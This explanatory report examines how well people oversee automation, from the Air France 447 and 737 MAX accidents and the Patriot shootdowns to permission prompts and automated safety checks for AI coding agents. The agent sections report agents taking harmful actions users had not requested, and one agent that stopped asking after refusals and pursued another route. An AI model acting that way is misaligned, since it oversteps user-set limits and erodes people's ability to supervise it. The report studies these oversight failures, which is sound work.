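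The BEA's broadest criticism was that the safety assessment relied on pilots both to control the aircraft and to diagnose the fault, when a single shock could stop them from doing either. It called this a "common failure mode". If a crew fails at each task in one emergency in 100, and the failures are independent, it will fail at both in only one in 10,000. But if the same confusion causes both failures, the crew could fail at both in almost one emergency in 100. Two pilots may likewise be a weaker safeguard than two independent checks, because the same alarms startle both.

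### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crews were already flying by hand when software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) began moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. They had to take back control of the stabiliser. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. To disable MCAS, they had to use two other switches that cut off electric power to the stabiliser.

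According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with ordinary use of the controls, immediately relieve the force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On this basis, Boeing classed the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

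Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and not the faulty sensor that might cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. The test pilots therefore had one clear symptom to respond to, while the airline pilots had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first.

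Three crews faced the failure, and each responded differently:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | They countered several nose-down movements, then cut off power to the stabiliser. When the captain restored it, the problem returned, so he cut it off again. | They completed the flight, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. |
| Lion Air flight 610, October 2018 | They countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. | All 189 people on board died. |
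| Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, March 2019 | They cut off the power, but the aircraft was still set nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches were apparently back on shortly before impact, and MCAS acted again. | All 157 people on board died. |

The first Lion Air crew showed that pilots could deal with the failure, but the safety assessment depended on nearly every crew doing so quickly. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that Boeing assumed a response within three seconds, while both Lion Air crews took about eight. According to the Indonesian investigation's findings, reproduced by AirInsight, the pilots reacted to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS itself. They naturally pulled on the column first, which delayed their use of the switches.

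Reacting quickly would not have been enough on its own. The crew of flight 610 responded to MCAS repeatedly, but this only delayed the next nose-down movement each time. Like the pilots of Air France 447, they could act without having understood the problem, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also criticised the assumptions about response times. According to CBS News, the investigation found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. The four seconds may include one second for recognising the problem, which the Indonesian figure leaves out. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in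 six internal documents but did not tell the FAA.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines how to respond to the failure and assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it with the switches about 12 seconds after the push began. One slow response does not disprove the FAA's estimate, but the estimate was already hard to defend because a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds.

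The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a fault would set off, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. A realistic test would also have to surprise the pilots, because people who know a failure is coming recognise it more easily.

### Longer warnings and gradual handovers

The most obvious remedy for a late takeover is an earlier warning, but how early it should come depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that found less than seven seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded ten seconds seemed adequate. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* found that a fixed seven seconds often failed to meet drivers' needs for safety and comfort, especially in complex conditions, and recommends adjusting the warning to the traffic and the driver.

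A car can only give a long warning if it can foresee the problem. At 30 metres a second, it must recognise a problem 300 metres away to give ten seconds' warning, and 1.8 kilometres away to give a minute's. It can use a map to foresee the end of a motorway, but no sensor can tell it in advance that a load will fall off the lorry in front. Predictions also become less certain further ahead, so a car that warns earlier will probably give more false alarms.

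A staged handover uses the available time better. The car could ask the driver to look up, wait until a camera and the steering wheel detect that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are on the wheel, and only then hand over the steering. This fits Merat and colleagues' finding that drivers steer better after a predictable switch. But the car has to keep driving safely throughout, so a staged handover works for a planned exit from the motorway but may not work if a sensor has just failed.

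### Sharing the controls

Continuous shared control avoids an abrupt handover by keeping the person at the controls all the time. In a car, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the computer has chosen. The driver can feel through the wheel which way the automation is steering, and can go along with it or push harder to overrule it.

In 2012, Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer tested shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer together, with 42 people in a driving simulator. On curves, drivers with shared control had a maximum deviation from the intended path 11% smaller than drivers steering by hand, and they made fewer steering corrections. Full automation reduced the deviation by 35%, so when the automation worked, keeping the driver involved meant giving up some of the benefit.

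Drivers can also come to depend on the guiding force. In 2015, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, Abbink and Joost de Winter switched it off without warning while 32 people were driving in a simulator. People who had been guided continuously steered worse for a short time afterwards, but those who had been guided only when they strayed too far did not. Continuous guidance kept drivers in their lane better while it worked, so designers again have to choose between routine performance and readiness for failure.

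Feeling the controls also helps with only some problems. On Air France 447, neither pilot could easily tell what the other was doing with his control stick, and linked sticks might have let one feel that the other was pulling the nose up. On the 737 MAX, the pilots could feel strong forces on the column but could not tell from them what was causing the trouble or how to stop it. Shared control also requires people to keep their hands on the controls, so a driver could not read or work during the journey.

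### Stopping without the person

A machine can also be designed to reach a safe state if nobody takes over. United Nations rules for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways require the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. Automatic stopping protects a driver who has fallen ill or asleep, and driverless services depend on it.

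A stationary car is not necessarily safe, though. If it stops in a motorway lane, it becomes an obstacle to other drivers. Reaching the hard shoulder is better but requires the car to change lanes, possibly with the equipment that has just failed. Engineers therefore have to provide backup brakes, steering, power and sensors, which adds to the cost. A car that can stop safely from any situation also needs much less help from its driver.

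An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and holding its last settings can be unsafe. When the automatic thrust disconnected on Air France 447, the engines stayed at 84% of their maximum fan speed because the crew had just set the aircraft to slow down slightly. Level flight needed 95%, so the crew would have had to add thrust soon even if they had left the other controls alone.

An automatic stop also works against a silent failure only if the machine can detect it. MCAS could have detected its fault, because the 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. They disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, but the original software activated MCAS on a high reading from only one. Boeing's revised version compares the two and does not activate MCAS when they disagree substantially, so the crew no longer has to rescue the aircraft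 from that fault.

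## Does asking a person to approve each action make it safer?

A takeover often goes wrong because the machine has already acted and the person has to catch up. If the machine has to wait for approval, the person can take as long as they need. AI agents do this with permission prompts, messages that ask the user whether the agent may, for example, run a command or delete a file.

### Approval, veto and review

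A person can approve an action before it happens, veto it within a time limit, or review it afterwards. What happens when the person isn't paying attention depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | If the person doesn't respond | If the person responds without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens. | The action goes ahead. |
| Veto within a time limit | The action goes ahead. | The action goes ahead, unless they object to everything. |
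| Review afterwards | The action has already happened. | Any error remains. |

Asking people to approve each action interrupts them more than the other arrangements do, which encourages them to approve actions without checking them. Reviewing actions afterwards interrupts people least, but it works only for actions that someone can undo. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back a password that an agent has published.

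### Following a wrong instruction

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran some of the best-known early experiments on automation bias. In one published in 1999, a group of 80 students did simulated flight tasks on a computer. They steered with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

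Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, says the researchers told the students who had an automated aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

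The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid was right about 88 events, so someone who simply obeyed it would have done almost as well, which means the students added very little by checking it.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did being told to verify all of the aid's output or seeing the word "Verify" beside each of its instructions. Students whose training covered these specific errors followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training) but missed just as many unannounced events.

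Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes a simulator study in which nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire, and the pilots later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown. People may therefore know how to check a machine's advice and still not do it.

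The students in the experiments were steering at the same time, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if they did nothing. An agent can wait for its user, so time pressure should be less of a problem with permission prompts. But the students had gauges they knew to be accurate, while an agent's user may have no independent source to check against.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The Army initially gave guidance not to use automatic mode, but began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of the response.

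During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, but the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and it fired. American Forces Press Service (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the mistake to a failure in the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The command's investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent.

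Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. In effect, the commanders had added an approval step, and the officer gave approval without realising it because, like the Asiana pilot, he had lost track of what his action would do in the current mode.

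The crews also had little reason to doubt the machine. Hawley notes that earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. The Patriot community instead emphasised "trusting the system without question". Operators who wanted to check a classification also had little to check it against. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

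Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the system recognises every missile and mistakes an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. It would still flag about four friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, so almost a third of its targets would be friendly. Any alarm for a rare event has this problem, but here a false alarm can lead to a missile being fired at a friendly aircraft.

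The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is more doubtful. He considers a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, and thinks even good training may not make people reliable supervisors. Approval can also take too long. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

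The two shootdowns suggest that a person's approval adds little protection if the person has no independent information and has learned to trust the machine.

### Permission prompts for a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the share had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

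An approval rate of 97% does not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users do reject some plans, but they may do so because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous. To measure how carefully users check commands, a test has to include some that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action. Its published totals imply the following results:

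| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89% (937 commands). Using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. The testers added little because they blocked only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Perhaps the commands that the check missed had less obvious signs of danger.

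Testers also blocked a smaller share of commands later in a session, down from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

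People may also be more careful with their own work than the low figures suggest. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. A better test would replace the text of a prompt in the same harmless way while developers work on their own projects.

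The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the automated check wrongly block safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command and be useless. In a separate test of an earlier version of the check, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had caught at least some of them.

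Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Agents took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. However, users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have given their agents different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common harm is under either arrangement.

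Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it run for longer, so independent researchers should repeat the tests. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, and people would have to be much more careful in real projects to close it. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips permission checks, so for these users the automated check adds review where there was none. Anthropic made the check the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

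### Setting rules in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying travel insurance and reading private messages.

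One group approved every action. In another, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action:

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
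| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically. Once Yan included the time spent setting rules, this group did not spend reliably less time on oversight than those who approved everything.

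The evidence for a difference between rules and approving every action is stronger than the evidence for a difference between rules and the model's review, which was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Late in the study, Yan added participants only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random. People in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, which suggests that designers can't use this feeling to judge how well an arrangement protects people.

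Yan's participants blocked far more actions than Anthropic's testers, but the two tasks were very different. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, so the actions to catch were far more common than in Anthropic's test. The descriptions were also in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Unrequested actions also aren't necessarily harmful. Nearly 90% of those who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea.

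### How developers supervise agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true level of care is probably lower.

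People review some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters said they look more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if the request makes the danger clear, but a harmful command can look routine. Deadlines can also keep people from reviewing as carefully as they intend. One developer with three hours to deliver described asking for the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading any of it.

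Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. After one interviewee refused several requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and tried another route, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Looking for an alternative may be what the user wants, unless they objected to the goal and not just the command. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean. They also want prompts to show whether an action can be undone, and they warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired.

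Approving individual actions is only part of overseeing an agent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before starting, worked out a plan with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as assuming code was correct because it had passed its tests. This saves a lot of reading, but tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for, and the agent may have written the tests itself.

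As developers gain experience with agents, they seem to move from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent as it works ("on the loop"). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupted it more often. They were therefore not necessarily paying less attention. In the paper's own survey of 203 developers, most said that agents had reduced their workload, though many still found supervising them mentally demanding. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of developers using agents on their own tasks, also treats them as supervisory controllers. Neither the session records nor the survey shows whether interrupting an agent catches more mistakes than approving its actions one by one.

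### Supporting the overseer or replacing the prompts

Mitchell and colleagues think that overseeing agents wears down people's attention as well as the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. Users have to judge each step while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than they can read, so they fall back on quick, habitual judgements.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents whose plans sound more confident and are easier to skim, and users will then examine those plans even less.

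The decline in Anthropic's test is consistent with a loss of attention, which a break might restore, but it does not show that anyone lost a skill. The feedback loop is plausible but unconfirmed. Researchers could test it by training one agent on approvals from rested users and an otherwise identical agent on approvals from tired users, then comparing how easily people spot each agent's mistakes. A critic could also argue that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that agents take actions, whereas search engines return results for the user to judge. Experienced users do interrupt their agents more often, which suggests some adaptation.

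Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, which have very different amounts of support:

| Remedy | Example | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's. | This kind of forced judgement reduced overreliance in a meal-planning task but did not help physicians classify heart sounds. |
| Fewer, better decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work, and the user reviews all the changes together. | Users reject plans far more often than commands, but this may reflect preferences as well as errors. |
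| Monitoring the overseer | The employer plants known errors or checks whether reviews are getting shorter. | Planted commands revealed how little a large group of testers caught, but measuring one person takes many of them. |
| Training and exercises | Users learn about automation bias and regularly work without AI. | Training reduced wrongly followed instructions in Skitka's experiment, but not missed events. |
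| Breaks and rotation | Several people share a long task. | Alternating half hours kept performance steady in Mackworth's experiments. |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work. | Mitchell and colleagues base this on a conceptual framework. |

Their list includes automated checks, so they do not oppose Anthropic's approach. But they would use machines for properties that require no judgement, and Anthropic's check also has to judge whether the user has consented to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed changes does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

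Replacing most approval prompts with an automated check could make the remaining ones more worthwhile. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous. If the check catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others, it blocks about nine dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. If a person reviewed only those 49 or so actions, almost one in five would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if they reviewed everything. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tests. In practice, Claude usually looks for a safer route after a block, and the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

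The person would not see a dangerous action that the check allowed, though they would probably have approved it anyway. To catch it, someone has to review a record of what the agent did. More than half of the practitioners that Salerno and colleagues surveyed wanted such a record. A later review cannot undo an irreversible action, so a careful person's approval is most worth the interruption for actions of that kind.

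## How much safety does a human last line of defence add?

A human reviewer who stops only some of an agent's dangerous actions still prevents some harm. The amount prevented depends on how often the agent attempts such actions and how often the reviewer misses them.

### Multiplying the barriers

Engineers usually protect a dangerous process with several barriers in a row, such as a control system, an alarm, an operator who responds to the alarm and an automatic shutdown. Harm occurs only if all of them fail. The psychologist James Reason compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up.

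If the machine and the person are the only two barriers, the rate of harm is λm, where λ is the rate at which the machine fails dangerously and m is the share of those failures that the person doesn't stop. Suppose that a company replaces an old machine with a more reliable one, and its operators become worse at catching failures:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per 100,000 hours | 10 | 1 |
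| Share the operator misses | 30% | 80% |
| Harms per 100,000 hours | 3 | 0.8 |
| Harms the operator prevents per 100,000 hours | 7 | 0.2 |

Harm falls by almost three-quarters. Any machine with fewer than three dangerous failures per 100,000 hours would be safer than the old arrangement even if nobody watched it.

The number of harms the operator prevents, λ(1 − m), has fallen by a factor of 35, from 7 to 0.2 per 100,000 hours. Most of this fall is because the new machine fails less often. An operator who still caught 70% of failures would prevent only 0.7 harms per 100,000 hours. A small company might never see its operator prevent any harm, but if such machines ran for 10 million hours a year across an industry, even the less effective operators would prevent 20 harms a year.

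### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the machine's failure rate by the person's miss rate, m, is valid only if m is the rate for the failures that reach the person. Engineers go wrong when they measure m in one set of conditions and apply it to another, or when they assume that a fault in the machine doesn't affect the information the person relies on.

Suppose a machine fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours and its operator normally misses only one failure in 100. The expected rate of harm is 0.01 per 100,000 hours. Now suppose a tenth of the failures come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the operator's display, so the operator sees nothing wrong. The operator misses all of those and 1% of the rest, and the rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.109, which is 11 times the first estimate. Training the operator to catch every other failure would reduce the rate only to 0.1,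 while giving the display its own sensor would bring it back to 0.01.

Two barriers can fail together because they share equipment, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In a version of this on the Boeing 737 MAX, the faulty sensor that made the software push the nose down also set off the misleading alerts that confused the pilots. Barriers that share no equipment can also fail together because the same cases are hard for both. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people blocked a smaller share of the commands that the automated check had missed than of those it had caught.

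### Interventions that cause harm

The multiplication also leaves out the harm people cause when they intervene unnecessarily. If operators in the example cause 0.3 harms per 100,000 hours by interfering with a machine that is working properly, that hardly matters with the old machine, where they prevent seven. With the new one they prevent 0.2 and cause 0.3, so the company would be slightly safer without them.

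The same arithmetic applies to a person who checks a machine's decisions. Let a be the share of decisions the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. The person improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than as. If the person corrects half the machine's errors, they can afford to spoil this many of its right answers:

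| Machine's accuracy | Right answers the person can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 1 in 5 |
| 90% | about 1 in 18 |
| 99% | about 1 in 198 |

A reviewer who helps a mediocre machine can therefore harm a good one without becoming any less skilled.

However, this treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't. If an operator wrongly stops a conveyor belt, the factory loses a few minutes, but if the operator misses a fault, someone might lose an arm. An operator who can only stop the belt may therefore be worth having even if most stops are unnecessary. A pilot or surgeon has no such harmless option, as the copilot's reaction on Air France 447 showed.

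### Putting a number on people

Engineers who assess the risk of a plant or vehicle need a value for m before anything has gone wrong. Nuclear analysts use human error probabilities. They break an accident sequence down into tasks, such as noticing an alarm, diagnosing the fault and closing a valve. They give each task a basic probability of failure, then adjust that probability for conditions such as stress, training and the time available.

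The best-known source of these probabilities is a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. It puts the chance that a control room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event at about 1 in 10 after ten minutes and 1 in 1,000 after half an hour, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten either way. These estimates are reasonable for a crew that keeps gathering evidence and reconsidering, but far too low for one that settles early on a mistaken explanation, as the controllers of the Michigan pipeline did when they misread their alarms for over 17 hours.

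Swain and Guttmann also offered a correction for tasks or people that are likely to fail together. If someone would fail with probability N on their own but is highly dependent on a colleague who has just failed, their probability of failure becomes (1 + N)/2. If two highly dependent operators would each fail once in 100 times on their own, both fail about once in 200 times, so adding the second operator only halves the risk.

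An analyst has to judge how dependent the operators are, but has little evidence to go on. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a research report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues from the same regulator, lists dependency and errors of commission (harmful actions rather than omissions) among the key gaps in the data. These are the two cases in which simple multiplication fails. The regulator draws on experiments with licensed operators, records of their training sessions and laboratory studies of novices, and has built its own simulator facility to collect more data.

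Chemical and oil companies generally use a cruder method called layer of protection analysis. Analysts conventionally assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, so the response reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. For the response to count, the operator must have enough time and a clear, practised procedure to follow. The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem, so if a faulty sensor caused it, an alarm that relies on that sensor does not count.

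A tenfold limit still allows the assumption that a person will catch nine out of ten hazards, and people in many experiments have done much worse. Those people mostly had to find failures that nobody had announced, whereas the credit covers only hazards that set off an alarm. Someone who is watching without an alarm should not get the same credit.

Carmakers make a similar judgement under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of a car's electrical and electronic systems. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. The last rating, called controllability, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control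 or uncontrollable). Together the three ratings determine how rigorously the company must engineer the system, from level A to level D, the strictest.

For a failure that could kill someone in a common driving situation, the required level is D if the failure is rated C3, C if it is rated C2 and B if it is rated C1. The more engineers rely on the driver, the less rigorous they have to be with the machine. If they overestimate the driver, they may end up with weak safeguards in both the machine and the human, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

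According to *Agonising Over ASILs* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018), a failure counts as C3 if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. Whether a failure meets this threshold is hard to establish by testing. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* cites a code of practice that recommends testing 20 drivers and requires all of them to pass. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, the chance of 20 in a row passing would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so a perfect result is good evidence that more than 85% can. By the same reasoning, it takes 29 drivers, all passing, to show that more than 90% can cope, and 299 to show it for 99%.

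Controllability also depends heavily on whether the driver already has a reflex for the problem. Ellims and Monkhouse, who were developing electric motors that fit inside a car's wheels, made a motor malfunction so that it pulled the car to one side. In 89 test runs, drivers generally reacted within half a second, apparently because the pull felt like a gust of wind. But they were already steering when the motor malfunctioned. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which partial automation reached its limit in a bend, and all 32 drivers strayed into the oncoming lane. If these drivers were representative, it is unlikely that even 10% of drivers could handle that bend, let alone 90%.

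To address this problem, Brewer and colleagues assessed partly automated steering twice, once for an engaged driver and once for an inattentive one. They treated inattention as misuse that a carmaker should foresee, and noted that it can raise the level of rigour required. For cars that need no driver, they assumed the worst rating, C3. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose rating such cars on how reliably they can switch to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. They would base the rating on the lower end of the confidence interval, not the average, and would require separate evidence for different faults and driving conditions. Carmakers could usefully be as strict when assessing human drivers.

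### Counting rescues as well as accidents

Accident statistics are an incomplete measure of how pilots affect safety, because they leave out the flights on which a pilot prevented an accident. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report, note that analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. Some companies have concluded that aircraft would be safer without pilots.

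Holbrook and colleagues compare this to a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald worked on in the Second World War. Allied planners wanted to add armour to their aircraft and mapped the bullet holes in those that came back. They first thought of armouring the places with the most holes. Wald argued for the places with none, because aircraft hit there had not returned to be counted. In aviation safety the missing cases are the successful ones. An investigator who studies only crashes sees each failure that a crew missed and hardly any that a crew caught:

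| Machine | Person | Result | Typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Stops the failure | No harm | Often none |
| Fails | Misses the failure | Harm | Accident report, possibly citing human error |
| Works | Leaves it alone | No harm | None |
| Works | Intervenes wrongly | Harm, or only delay | Accident report if there is harm |

An investigator needs the first two rows to estimate m, because 80 accidents in which a crew failed to deal with a malfunction could have come from 100 malfunctions or from a million.

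Holbrook and colleagues cite an industry and government working group which found that crews have to intervene in a malfunction on 20% of flights, usually without any further trouble. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, uses this figure to estimate how many times crews intervene for every accident. From 2007 to 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every accident. If crews intervened on 20% of them, there were about 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents, there were about 157,000 interventions for every accident that involved human error.

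Counting every malfunction a crew handled as a rescue overstates the pilots' contribution, because many would have done no harm if ignored, and an automatic system could have dealt with others. If one intervention in 10,000 prevented an accident, pilots prevented about 16 accidents for each one to which human error contributed. If the figure was one in a million, they prevented about one accident for every six to which human error contributed. We can't tell from the available data which figure is closer to the truth. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, which describes a joint test by NASA and the US aviation regulator in a Boeing 737 simulator, acknowledges that there is little or no data on how many accidents crews avert.

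I would not read the 80% figure as the share of accidents that would disappear without pilots either.

Accidents blamed on "human error" include those in which the crew created the problem and those in which the crew failed to solve a problem the aircraft had created. Removing the pilots would prevent only the first kind. It would also expose the aircraft to every malfunction that crews now handle, unless machines could handle them instead.

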